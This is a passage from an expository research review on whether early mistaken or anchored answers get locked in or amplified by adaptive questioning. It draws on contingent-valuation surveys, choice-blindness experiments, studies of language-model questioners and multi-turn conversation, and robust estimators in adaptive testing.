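Valuation surveys come closer to adaptive elicitation. Economists use them to put a value on things that people don't buy directly, such as cleaner air or a protected lake. A common format asks whether the person would pay some opening price and follows a yes with a higher price and a no with a lower one. Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, modelled how the opening price could distort the answers. If W is what the person would pay before the survey and b is the opening price, the person answers later questions as though the value were

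W̃ = (1 − α)W + αb

where α is the strength of the pull, from 0 for none to 1 for a person who adopts the opening price completely. Subtracting b from both sides gives W̃ − b = (1 − α)(W − b), so the altered value stays on the same side of the opening price as the original one. As Bhattacharya and Isen (2008), in *On Inferring Demand for Health Care in the Presence of Anchoring*, explain, researchers can therefore take the first answer at face value but not the later ones.

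Suppose the traveller would pay $100 for the room and α is 0.36. If the questioner opens with $50, the traveller says yes, and W̃ becomes 0.64 × 100 + 0.36 × 50, or $82. The traveller then says no to $90, so the questioner puts the value between $50 and $90. If the questioner opens with $150 instead, the traveller says no and W̃ becomes $118. The traveller then says yes to $110, so the questioner puts the value between $110 and $150. The two ranges don't overlap, and neither contains $100. More questions would narrow the estimate towards $82 in the first case and $118 in the second.

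The anchor would have the same effect if the questions weren't adaptive. If a fixed list opened with $50 and then went through all the other prices, the traveller would still switch from yes to no at $82. Because the fixed questionnaire ends up with the same error, an anchor can cause lock-in without causing amplification.

Estimates of the pull vary widely. In an early experiment, Samples used opening values from $1 to $8,000 and consistently found significant differences in people's final bids (*A Note On The Existence Of Starting Point Bias*). The 0.36 in the example is Herriges and Shogren's estimate, from a study in Iowa, for people who used the site for recreation. They found no evidence of a pull among local residents. Chien, Huang and Shaw (2005) estimated a pull of 0.65 in a study of the health benefits of cleaner air in Taiwan (*A general model of starting point bias*).

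Bhattacharya and Isen asked Stanford students what they would pay for a visit to the student health centre, choosing the opening price at random. By their estimates, opening with $50 instead of $5 raised the average valuation by more than $7, or about 60%. Students were also 12 percentage points more likely to accept the opening price when the question called for a yes or no than when it asked in neutral terms what they would have done. A high opening price may therefore raise valuations partly because some people agree to the first price they hear. Flachaire and Hollard, in *Starting-point bias and respondent uncertainty in dichotomous choice contingent valuation surveys*, similarly found that people who were unsure tended to say yes in a survey about the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

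### Can a slip become an anchor?

The follow-up price could cause amplification if it also pulled people's answers. Suppose the traveller who would pay $100 hears an opening price of $50 and says no by mistake. The questioner then mentions $25, whereas it would have mentioned $90 after a correct yes. Assume that the follow-up price has a pull of 0.3 and the opening price has none. The traveller's valuation would become $77.50 after the mistake and $97 after the correct answer, and later answers would reflect the changed valuation even if the traveller made no more mistakes. A fixed questionnaire would mention the same second price either way, so a mistake couldn't have this effect.

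Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, provide the most direct test. They surveyed 1,494 people in Spain about how much of their monthly consumption they would give up for perfect health. The first question proposed a randomly chosen cut of 12.5%, 25% or 50%, and the second depended on the answer. Participants then stated an exact amount. In the first two questions, 46% of those who started at 12.5% indicated that they would give up more than a quarter of their consumption, compared with 60% of those who started at 25% and 69% of those who started at 50%. The exact amounts also rose with the opening figure.

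The pull of the opening figure is hard to separate from that of the follow-up because people who value health highly tend to accept the opening figure and so see a higher one next. As in adaptive consumer surveys, a simple analysis mixes the effect of the follow-up with the preferences that led to it. In that analysis, the follow-up had a pull of 0.47 and the opening figure had almost none. Burone and Leitner corrected for this by using influences on the first answer that should be unrelated to how much a person values health, such as whether they were using a phone or a laptop. The opening figure then had a pull of 0.34 or 0.42, depending on the model. The follow-up had a pull of only 0.10 or 0.03, and neither of these two estimates was statistically significant.

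This is some evidence that a mistaken answer doesn't usually anchor later answers through the next price it leads to. But the estimates for the follow-up have standard errors of 0.17 to 0.19, so they are compatible with no pull or with a pull of more than a third. They also depend on the assumption that the type of device and the other influences affected the final amount only through the follow-up. The answers were noisy too, since only about half of the participants gave consistent answers before the survey invited them to correct them.

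Researchers who need only an average can sometimes avoid most of the bias from opening prices. *Implications of Bid Design and Willingness-To-Pay Distribution for Starting Point Bias* (Veronesi, Alberini and Cooper, 2011) found in simulations that a balanced, symmetric set of prices can keep the bias very modest even when anchoring is strong. Low opening prices pull some people's answers down and high ones pull others' up, so the errors tend to offset each other in the average. A personal assistant can't rely on this, because each user hears only one opening price and the error in that user's estimate remains.

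A follow-up question can still make estimates more precise, even after correcting for anchoring. Some earlier studies had concluded that the correction cancelled this gain, but *Heterogeneous anchoring in dichotomous choice valuation framework* found that the gain remained when the analysis separated people who are likely to anchor from people who are not.

### Choosing the parts of a product in sequence

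Order can also affect later answers by changing how much effort people put into them. In three field experiments, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010, *Order in Product Customization Decisions*) varied the order in which customers chose the features of a custom-made suit or a car. The order changed how often customers accepted the company's suggested default, which affected the design of the suits and the design and price of the cars.

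An earlier version of *Order in Product Customization Decisions* attributes this to mental fatigue. Customers who start with features that have many options get tired of choosing, so they accept more defaults later, even for features with only a few options. Customers who start with the features with few options show little of this effect.

The early answers in this case may be accurate, but the later ones become less informative. If the questioner treats an accepted default as a considered choice, it will record the company's suggestion as the customer's preference. A questioner that maximises expected information gain could make this error more likely. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, whereas a choice among 32 options can provide up to five, so the scoring rule tends to favour questions with many options at the start, regardless of the respondent's patience. This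 is only a prediction, because the order of questions in these experiments did not depend on customers' answers.

### Defending an answer one never gave

People sometimes adopt an answer that isn't theirs. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness".

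Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, found that such mistakes can affect later preferences. When people chose again between the same two faces, those who had accepted a swap became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect in 2018. They secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues, and participants corrected only half of the changes. A week later, those who had accepted a reversed answer still held attitudes closer to it. The shift was considerably larger among people whom the researchers had asked to argue for the answer.

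These experiments suggest a second way that an early mistake could influence a person's later answers. If the travel assistant records "as cheap as possible" and later asks why saving money matters so much on this trip, the user may come up with reasons and start to believe them. The same could happen when the user makes no mistake but a language model misunderstands the answer. However, the researchers took care to hide the changes, and people still noticed many of them. Someone planning a real trip also has more reason to object to an error than someone judging strangers' faces.

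### Do preferences settle with practice?

If early answers strongly influence later ones because people are new to the task, practice should weaken that influence. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Contrasting NOAA guidelines with learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, tested this in a valuation survey that gave people repeated experience with the questions. They compared three possibilities: people have clear preferences from the start, discover them through repetition, or stay consistent with an arbitrary first answer. The results favoured discovery through repetition. As people gained experience, their answers came closer to what standard economic theory predicts, and the usual anchoring in two-step price questions disappeared.

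This conflicts with Ariely and colleagues' finding of no convergence over nine rounds of pricing. One possible reason is that people who price the same noise repeatedly can reuse or adjust their last price, so they learn little from the repetition. Ariely and colleagues also tested a market, in which groups of six to eight people bid against one another for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. Bids within each group became more alike, but the groups that had started with a high anchor stayed well above those that had started with a low one.

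Familiarity with the subject may matter more than practice at answering. The local residents in Herriges and Shogren's study, who presumably knew the place well, showed no sign of anchoring. In the Spanish survey, a high opening figure had less effect on people who could clearly imagine the choice and on those with a university education, though Burone and Leitner found no significant differences of this kind with their other model. If familiarity does matter, a travel assistant is less likely to anchor someone who visits Lisbon every year than someone who has never booked a hotel.

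### If preferences are constructed, what is an early error?

Economists and psychologists disagree about what these experiments reveal. According to the economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, people have underlying preferences and discover them through experience. The psychologist Paul Slovic helped develop the rival view that people often construct a preference when asked for one. Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues (2018), in *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, distinguish values that people discover from values that are just as consistent but shaped by the preceding prices.

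The strongest case that people construct their preferences comes from experiences they can't classify as good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some students whether they would pay to attend a poetry reading and others whether they would attend if someone paid them. When the students later learned it was free, those who had considered paying were more willing to go. In two further studies, people were unsure of the value of an experience even after trying a sample.

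But few preferences seem to be constructed from nothing. The business students knew which keyboard accessory and which wine they preferred, and everyone in the noise experiments wanted more money for a longer noise. They had no precise price in mind for any of these. This suggests that people often have firm preferences about which option is better and whether more of something is better or worse, along with a range of acceptable amounts that an early question can narrow to a single figure. If so, the debate matters most for questions about amounts, such as a budget.

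Some early answers are wrong on either view. If the Lisbon traveller misreads a question or hits the wrong key, or the questioner records the answer incorrectly, the recorded answer doesn't reflect what the traveller thought, whether or not they had a settled preference. An answer outside the traveller's acceptable range is also wrong, even if no single answer within that range is the right one.

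When an anchor moves someone within the range, there may be no true value to compare their answer with. Burone and Leitner don't assume that an unbiased valuation exists. They estimate what each person would have said after each of the three opening figures, and in one of their comparisons they count a person as better off than another only if this holds under all three. An assistant could apply the same standard to its recommendations. If the traveller would end up with the same hotel whichever price the assistant mentioned first, the anchor did no practical harm. Otherwise, the choice depends on something the traveller probably wouldn't accept as a reason.

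Path dependence and lock-in can still be measured on this view, but the definition of amplification needs a small change because it refers to a final error, which requires a true value. Researchers can instead measure how much different openings change people's final answers, and compare that difference between an adaptive conversation and a fixed questionnaire of the same length. The valuation and customisation experiments varied the opening but did not make this comparison, so they show that early questions can have lasting effects, but not that adaptation makes those effects larger.

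## Do language models that ask the questions recover from a wrong start?

Language models often recover poorly from a wrong start. When the details of a task arrive over several messages, models tend to make an early guess and stick to it, and models from 2026 still lose accuracy in such conversations. A badly chosen first question does much less harm, provided the model keeps asking. But none of these studies gives a questioner a false answer about someone's preferences and then compares adaptive questions with fixed ones, so the evidence on whether adaptive questions amplify an early error is indirect.

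A bad result can come from different failures. Suppose the traveller going to Lisbon carelessly typed "as cheap as possible". The assistant may never ask a question that would bring up the quiet room. It may ask and learn that quiet matters, but not update its estimate of what the traveller wants. Or it may have already drafted an itinerary full of hostels, and keep that draft, only adding earplugs to the packing list. These failures need different remedies, and a single score for the whole conversation doesn't show which one occurred.

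### Two kinds of questioner

The simplest way to have a language model ask the questions is to let it continue the conversation. At each turn, the model reads the transcript and writes whatever question seems best, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 interviews about articles, morals and email addresses. Because the transcript is its only record, a wrong answer doesn't permanently rule anything out, and the model can revise its conclusions if later messages contradict them. It can also overlook correct answers. In one game of 20 Questions that Choudhury and colleagues describe, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the mystery person was male and still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as candidates.

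The alternative is to keep an explicit list of hypotheses and score questions by expected information gain. BED-LLM, the program that Choudhury and colleagues built, does this by using a language model for each part of the calculation. A round of 20 Questions goes as follows:

1. The model writes a list of people who might be the answer. It writes them all in one go, with an instruction to vary them, and the program aims for at least 15. (When the researchers sampled 200 names independently, a few famous people such as Vincent van Gogh made up most of them.)
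2. For each name, the program goes back over every question so far and has the model estimate how likely the recorded answer would be if this were the right person. It drops the name if any of these probabilities is below 0.2.
3. Names from the previous round stay on the list if they also fit the newest answer. If the list is still too short, the model writes more names, which go through the same filter. The program makes up to three attempts.
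4. The program treats all the remaining names as equally likely.
5. The model proposes 15 questions. The program works out the expected information gain of each one from the model's answer probabilities and asks the best.
6. The answer joins the record and the next round begins. If only one name is left, the program asks whether that is the person, and carries on if the answer is no.

For film preferences, each hypothesis is a paragraph describing someone's taste. The program aims for at least five of these, compares eight multiple-choice questions each round, and asks five questions in total.

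BED-LLM did much better than simply prompting the same model to ask good questions. In 20 Questions, its success rate was 37 percentage points higher on average, and with it GPT-4o identified 86 of 100 celebrities instead of 45. The film test used 200 simulated users, whose profiles another model had written from real people's ratings. BED-LLM's recommendations suited these users better, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model.

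Much of the improvement came from the filter. Without it, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%. Hiding the earlier questions and answers from the model when it estimated how a candidate would answer also helped. Showing them at that step lowered the success rate in 11 of 15 comparisons, raised it in two and left it unchanged in two.

### Can a hypothesis return after a wrong answer?

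The filter also makes a wrong answer hard to undo. Suppose the mystery person is the painter Frida Kahlo and the respondent says by mistake that the person is male. A language model will put nearly all its probability on "no" when asked whether Kahlo is male, so she falls below the cut-off of 0.2 and the program drops her from the list. The model may list her again in a later round, despite instructions to list only people who fit every clue, but the program will apply the same filter to the same wrong answer and drop her again. A better language model would not fix this, because it would put even more probability on "no".

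Asking the question a second time wouldn't help. If the respondent answered correctly this time, the record would contain both a yes and a no to the same question. One of those answers is improbable for almost every candidate, so the program would reject nearly all of them. When the list is short, the program generates more names and then, if necessary, proposes questions without using the list, but it never removes an answer from the record.

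In the example with eight price bands, a questioner that assumed a 10% slip rate kept the true band at a low weight, and later answers raised that weight again. The BED-LLM filter would discard the band, because it gives the mistaken answer a probability of 0.1, which is below the cut-off. If the assumed slip rate were 25%, the filter would keep the true band, but it would also keep every other band, whatever the respondent said. The program also gives all the remaining candidates the same weight. If two candidates started equal, one that gives each of three recorded answers a probability of 0.9 should be about 47 times as likely as one that gives each a probability of 0.25.

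A wrong answer does less damage with film preferences, because a description of someone's taste can be wrong in one respect and right in others. If a user who likes horror films clicks the wrong option, the program will probably discard every profile that mentions a love of horror, but it can still learn that the user prefers slow, character-driven stories. The mistake still affects the recommendations, because the program also replaces any film that seems inconsistent with a recorded answer.

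No one knows how often this happens with real people. BED-LLM kept its advantage when one model asked the questions and a different one answered, so it tolerates some disagreement between them about the right answer. But the experiments included no deliberately wrong answers and compared BED-LLM only with other adaptive methods.

### Guesses that models do not abandon

A questioner that works only from the transcript has no filter that can lock out a hypothesis, but it still has trouble changing course. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. They split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time.

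In one of the problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long it takes until he has 60. In the split version, the detail about melting comes last. A model that answers before then will give three hours, and it has to discard that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

The models did much worse when the instructions arrived in pieces. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 39%, while its introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of 28%. Performance fell even in conversations of only two turns. To check whether rewording caused the drop, the researchers also gave models all the pieces at once as a list. A model's best results on a task were only slightly worse in conversation, but its reliability changed more, with a considerably wider gap between its best and worst attempts at the same task.

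Laban and colleagues traced the problem to models that answered too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier attempts. Everything the simulated user said was true, so the problem was mostly that the models didn't abandon drafts based on their own wrong guesses. The models also weren't told that the instructions were incomplete, whereas a program built to elicit preferences is designed to start with incomplete information.

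Later work found the same weakness in other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it on questions that require combining several facts, and reported that letting models look up documents improved their answers but did not close the gap. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, some from 2024, on coding tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. In 40 to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

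Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested something closer to a mistaken early answer. Their simulated users revealed details gradually, but also changed details they had already given and switched from one task to a related one. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York and later say Brooklyn instead. Each conversation contained two changes of each kind and ended with the complete, correct request. For four of the nine models, the table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, first with the whole request in one message and then in conversation.

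| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

Newer models have come out since, but these figures suggest that the problem isn't specific to 2025. GPT 5.5 solves almost all the maths problems when it sees the whole question, but gets about a fifth of them wrong in conversation. Three other models fell to zero on software repair. That seems to be a different problem, because Tack and colleagues found that several agents had reached their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching files.

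These main results combine all three kinds of change, so they don't isolate the effect of a correction. The simulated users also corrected themselves openly, whereas a traveller who never notices typing the wrong budget gives the assistant much less evidence of the mistake.

### How much harm do a model's own replies do?

If models rely too heavily on their earlier drafts, removing those drafts from the conversation should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the six tasks of Laban and colleagues and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Splitting the instructions lowered average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.14 for Luna and by up to 0.22 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but its loss was larger than Luna's.

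The researchers then replayed 2,973 of the finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain is only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions, which suggests that either the earlier replies are not the main problem or their good and bad effects largely cancel.

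The detailed results suggest that gains and losses offset each other. On tasks with right or wrong answers, removing the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also made 195 of 1,329 successes fail. Removing them helped a great deal with calling the right software functions (+0.22) and hurt with writing code (−0.13), where an earlier draft is often worth building on. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on average without its earlier replies.

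Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. But they had selected conversations that went badly, and some of those would have improved on a second attempt without any edit. To allow for this, they compared each edited replay with an unedited one in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Editing still raised the score by 0.08 on average.

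In the 237 conversations, replacing an earlier reply was only slightly more likely to help than replacing a later one. Overall, 32% of the replacements helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% did harm. A model's first draft therefore doesn't seem to have a special influence on what follows. This matches the theory for independent slips, where a wrong answer does about as much damage whenever it comes. But the replays kept the user's messages fixed, so they leave out one way in which an early reply could matter more. A real user who receives a list of hostels will respond to the list, and everything the user says next may depend on it.

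### Stopping before asking enough

A questioner can also go wrong by asking too little. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 5,251 problems in which they knew exactly what information was missing. For example, suppose an animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure of identifying it, a questioner needs to know whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, so the researchers describe the problem as missing three pieces of information. If the animal is a shark, though, the answer about gills can be enough, because none of the other three has them.

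In a set of logic puzzles, models almost always noticed that some information was missing. When asked how much, they judged only 0.6% of the incomplete problems to be complete. But when two pieces were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They were also poor at identifying the missing pieces in advance. With two missing, no model named exactly the right set more than 40% of the time, and telling them the correct number helped only a little.

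As a result, models often stopped asking before they had enough information to settle the question. In one set of maths problems, limiting them to one question per turn made this worse, and they tended to guess instead of asking more. Final accuracy can hide the problem because a model can sometimes be right without the user's answers. On the medical test MediQ, one moderately sized model got 60 to 70% of cases right from the opening description alone.

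Stopping early is especially harmful after a slip, because it locks in an error that more questions could have corrected. In the price-band example, the adaptive questioner had largely recovered from an early slip after seven questions, but not after three.

A poor first question did less damage. In logic puzzles with two or three missing pieces, Huang and colleagues compared conversations that started with a useful question with those where only the second question was useful. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups. The comparison is generous because it counts only conversations that were back on track by the second question. It shows that wasting one question need not matter, but it doesn't measure how often models recover after wasting one.

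Persistence seemed to matter more as the problems became harder. When one piece of information was missing, models that asked good questions in the first three turns were more likely to get enough information (a correlation of 0.60 across models). When three pieces were missing, this correlation disappeared, but good questions from the fourth turn onwards still correlated with success.

These results concern useless questions, each of which uses up a turn but leaves the questioner no worse informed. They don't cover false answers, which would misinform the questioner, because the program that answered the questions had the correct answers and always gave them.

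The same study separates failing to ask the right questions from failing to update on the answers. The researchers gave several models the same questions and answers from finished games of 20 Questions and asked each to name the hidden object. Stronger models got more of them right, so the weaker ones must have failed to use evidence they already had. The study also found that, in medical problems where one finding determines which test makes sense next, models that gathered all the necessary facts in the wrong order were less accurate than those that gathered them in the right order.

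### Training that rewards only the final result

Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to success, to train models to use tools and hold conversations. This doesn't necessarily teach a model to ask good questions or learn from the answers. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training can get stuck with both abilities weak. This locking happens during training and is different from lock-in within a single conversation.

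One of their tests is a preference-estimation task in which a simulated user has a hidden weight between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes. In each round, the model chooses two items and a few attributes on which to compare them, and the user says which item is better on those attributes. The model then revises its estimate of the weights. A comparison is informative only if each item is better on at least one of the chosen attributes. If one hotel is both cheaper and quieter than another, the user's preference for it doesn't show whether price or quiet matters more.

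During training, the rewards rose but the share of informative comparisons did not. To find out why, the researchers took the questions the model had asked and passed the answers to a better updating method. With that method, asking more informative questions was correlated with higher rewards, whereas the correlation was weak when the model did its own updating. A model that can't use a good answer gains little reward from asking a good question, so training does little to encourage good questions.

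The problem also runs the other way, because a model that asks uninformative questions gets little practice at updating. Zou and colleagues put this in a theorem. Let I measure how much an ideal Bayesian updater would learn from the model's questions, and let C measure how much progress towards the truth the model's own updating makes. When both are small, one step of training can improve them by at most roughly

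ΔI ≤ ηα · C and ΔC ≤ η(β₁ · I + β₂ · C)

where η is the size of the training step and α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. If C is close to zero, the questions can hardly improve, however many rounds of training the model has had. The result rests on several technical assumptions, but it explains why both abilities can stay weak together for a long time.

On MediQ, training also appeared to make a model less responsive to new information. When the researchers replaced every patient answer with "Unknown", accuracy fell from 41% to 31% before training and from 61% to 56% after it, so the trained model depended less on what the patient said. A measure of how consistently the model kept to its initial judgement rose from 79 to 93 after training. Some of this may be reasonable, since better first guesses need less revision, but the same tendency would make a wrong first guess harder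 to correct.

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AReW, uses hints about individual steps during training to give more credit to questions that drew out new information. The fuller version also gives more credit to updates that moved the estimate towards the truth. The table shows success rates on the preference task for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Two attributes per question | Three attributes per question |
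|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 10% |
| Reward for the final result only | 24% | 18% |
| Credit for informative questions added | 46% | 32% |
| Credit for good updates added as well | 49% | 80% |

With three attributes, most of the improvement came only when the model also got credit for updating, so better questions alone were not enough. The hints need to be fairly accurate. When the researchers reversed a tenth of them at random, the success rate fell from 80% to 40%, still above the 18% without hints.

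These training experiments used small models, and the simulated user in the preference task answered by a fixed rule. It is not yet known whether the largest commercial models have the same problem. OpenAI's older o4-mini, tested without further training, succeeded on 17% of the two-attribute tasks and 21% of the three-attribute tasks.

### Preferences that carry over into later sessions

Many assistants now store what they learn about a user and use it in later conversations, so a user's early mistake can outlast the conversation. Suppose the travel assistant saves the note "wants the cheapest option" after the careless answer about Lisbon. When the user plans another trip, it may not ask about budget.

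A stored note can also be harder to overturn than the answer behind it, because the note can leave out the assistant's doubt. In the example with two types of traveller, one honest answer was enough to outweigh the careless "cheap". If the assistant saves its conclusion as a fact and begins the next session 99% sure that the traveller is thrifty, the same honest answer lowers the probability only to 93%. It takes three such answers to make thrifty the less likely type.

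Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied how stored preferences affect tasks to which they are irrelevant. They wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent has to choose the settings of a professional tool while its memory contains personal details about the user. In one, the memory includes the user's liking for skimming novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. It may choose a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one.

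The researchers measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with an agent that had no memories. With memories of a trait such as impatience or thrift, the share was 38–83% across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With neutral memories, it was 5–12%. These are worst-case figures, because they refined each scenario over several attempts to make the effect as large as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers moved memories to scenarios with no words in common, the effect shrank by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

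The effect persisted when three widely used memory systems selected what to store and retrieve. These systems often stored a preference as a general instruction and dropped the circumstances in which the user had expressed it. This matters for elicitation because those circumstances would show that a preference for cheap hostels came from one distracted reply about one trip.

The memories in these scenarios were accurate, but they were applied too widely. Dabas and colleagues did not test what happens when an assistant stores a mistaken inference and then questions the same user again. If accurate memories can influence unrelated decisions, a false one could plausibly influence related decisions. How quickly new answers would correct it remains untested.

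### Can simulated users stand in for people?

A simple experiment would settle whether language models amplify early errors. Half the respondents would give a false first answer. Within each group, half would get adaptive questions and the rest a fixed list of the same length, and the researchers would compare the final errors. Simulated users would make the experiment cheap to run. They would work well enough for studying slips, because a researcher can replace one honest answer with a false one and leave the others unchanged. They are less suitable for studying anchors, because a simulated user would have to change its later answers as a person would.

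Earlier questions could not influence many of the simulated users in these studies. In the BED-LLM experiments, the model playing the user saw each question without the rest of the conversation. The rule behind the preference task of Zou and colleagues did not take earlier questions into account either. Good results with such users show how a questioner performs when respondents' preferences don't change.

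A simulated user that does see the conversation will react to it, but perhaps not as a person would. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how a model's answer to one question changes its answer to the next. The study covered 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. In the main condition, each model played an adult taking an opinion survey. Armstrong fixed the model's first answer as yes or no and measured the effect on the second by

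κ = ℓ(yes first) − ℓ(no first)

where ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the model says yes to the second question. A positive κ means that the second answer moves towards the first, like assimilation in human surveys, and a negative κ means that it moves away, like contrast.

The direction varied widely between models. The share of question pairs with a positive κ was 19% for one version of Llama 3.1, 56% for one version of Gemma 2 and 100% for the smallest Qwen3 model. Training also changed the share, from 93% for the basic version of Mistral 7B to 48% for the version trained to follow instructions. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the opening instructions described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

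People's early answers can also pull later ones closer or push them away, depending on the questions. In Armstrong's study, the questions stayed the same, and the direction of the effect changed with the model and its instructions. A researcher who used these models to test whether early answers pull later ones could therefore get opposite results from different models. Armstrong did not compare the models with people, and inserted the first answers instead of letting the models choose them, so the study doesn't show which model, if any, behaves most like people.

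Simulated respondents may also vary too little in their answers. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tried to test a language model for a regularity that Wang and colleagues had found in human polls, where the share of people giving different answers to two questions is the same in either order. The pilot used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose order effects changed direction in Armstrong's study. The model was almost certain of its answers for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and for seven of eight pairs when Kang told it to answer as a survey respondent. In a human poll, changing the order might move the share saying yes from 50 to 57%, but a model that says yes practically every time doesn't have a mix of answers that could shift in this way.

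A language model simulating a respondent could match the human regularity and still get human order effects wrong. Kang proves that the regularity also holds for a respondent who repeats the first answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answers the second question afresh. Suppose that probability is 30%, and that 80% of people would say yes to one question and 50% to the other if each came first. Asking the more popular question first raises the other's share from 50% to 59%, and the two answers differ 35% of the time in either order. Under this model, order effects should be larger when the two shares are further apart, but Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship in people (a correlation of 0.04).

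## How can the questioner be built to limit the hold of early answers?

A questioner can limit the effect of an early mistake fairly easily, for example by giving the first answers less weight, waiting longer before adapting its questions to the answers, or keeping probabilities that later answers can reverse. Anchoring is harder to deal with because it changes the answers these methods rely on. Many designs for language models address the model's own early guesses but not the user's mistakes.

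### Giving early answers less weight

In an ability test that uses the two-parameter model, the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability θ that solves

Σ a(u − P(θ)) = 0

The sum runs over the items, u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, P(θ) is the chance of a correct answer, and a is the item's discrimination. A slip on an item with a discrimination of 2 therefore has twice the weight in the estimate of a slip on an item with a discrimination of 1. Programs that always pick the most informative item tend to use highly discriminating items first.

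Early answers also move the running estimate furthest. If all n items so far matched the current estimate in difficulty and had the same discrimination, a, the latest answer moves the estimate by about 2/(an). When a is 1, the fourth answer moves it by half a standard deviation and the twentieth by a tenth. *To Weight or Not to Weight?* (Chang and Ying, 2008) attributes the slow recovery of people who fail the first few items to the easy, highly discriminating items that follow. It concludes that scoring needs some weighting to reduce its reliance on the opening items.

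Giving early answers less weight need not reduce precision much. If a test has 30 equally informative answers and the first five get half weight, the estimate is about as precise as one from 29 answers with full weight. Compared with equal weighting, a slip among the first five has 45% less influence, and a later slip has 9% more. In a five-question conversation, halving the weight of the first answer reduces precision by the equivalent of about a quarter of an answer. This is worth doing only if early answers are less reliable than later ones, perhaps because people are still working out what the questions mean. If slips are equally likely throughout, the weighting just makes later slips more harmful.

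In *Stabilizing Maximum Likelihood Estimation with a Damping Factor in the Initial Phase*, Tosun, Aybek and Sinan (2025) propose damping the estimate at the start of the test, which can keep the first answers from leading the program to choose items that are far too easy or too hard. If the damping ends before the test does, those answers still count fully in the final score.

Robust estimators discount answers according to how well the item suits the person. Mislevy and Bock proposed one in 1982, the biweight. In a common version, each answer has the weight

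(1 − (r/4)²)², where r = a(θ − b)

and b is the item's difficulty. The weight is zero if r is above 4 or below −4. For an item with a discrimination of 1.5, an answer keeps 74% of its weight if the difficulty is one unit from the estimated ability and 19% if it is two units away. An able person's miss on an easy item therefore counts for less and less as the estimate recovers. On artificial data, Mislevy and Bock's estimator had smaller errors than maximum likelihood even when people only occasionally guessed or were careless.

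The weighted estimator in Gao, Zhao and Wang's *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* also gives more weight to items close to the person's ability, and combines the answers with a prior. In simulations, it was substantially more accurate than traditional estimators for people whose answers included careless errors or lucky guesses, and it was also more accurate for people who answered normally. The result for normal answers is surprising because a correct model's likelihood already weights every answer properly, although estimates from a few badly matched items can still be biased. The estimator also performed well on real test data.

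These methods can backfire when an anchor skews the later answers. Suppose a traveller says they would pay $100 for a room, the assistant then mentions one at $200, and the traveller's next five valuations are all around $130. The first answer was the accurate one, but an estimator that discounts early answers, or answers that don't fit the rest, would give more weight to the five anchored ones.

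### Choosing questions that could contradict the first answer

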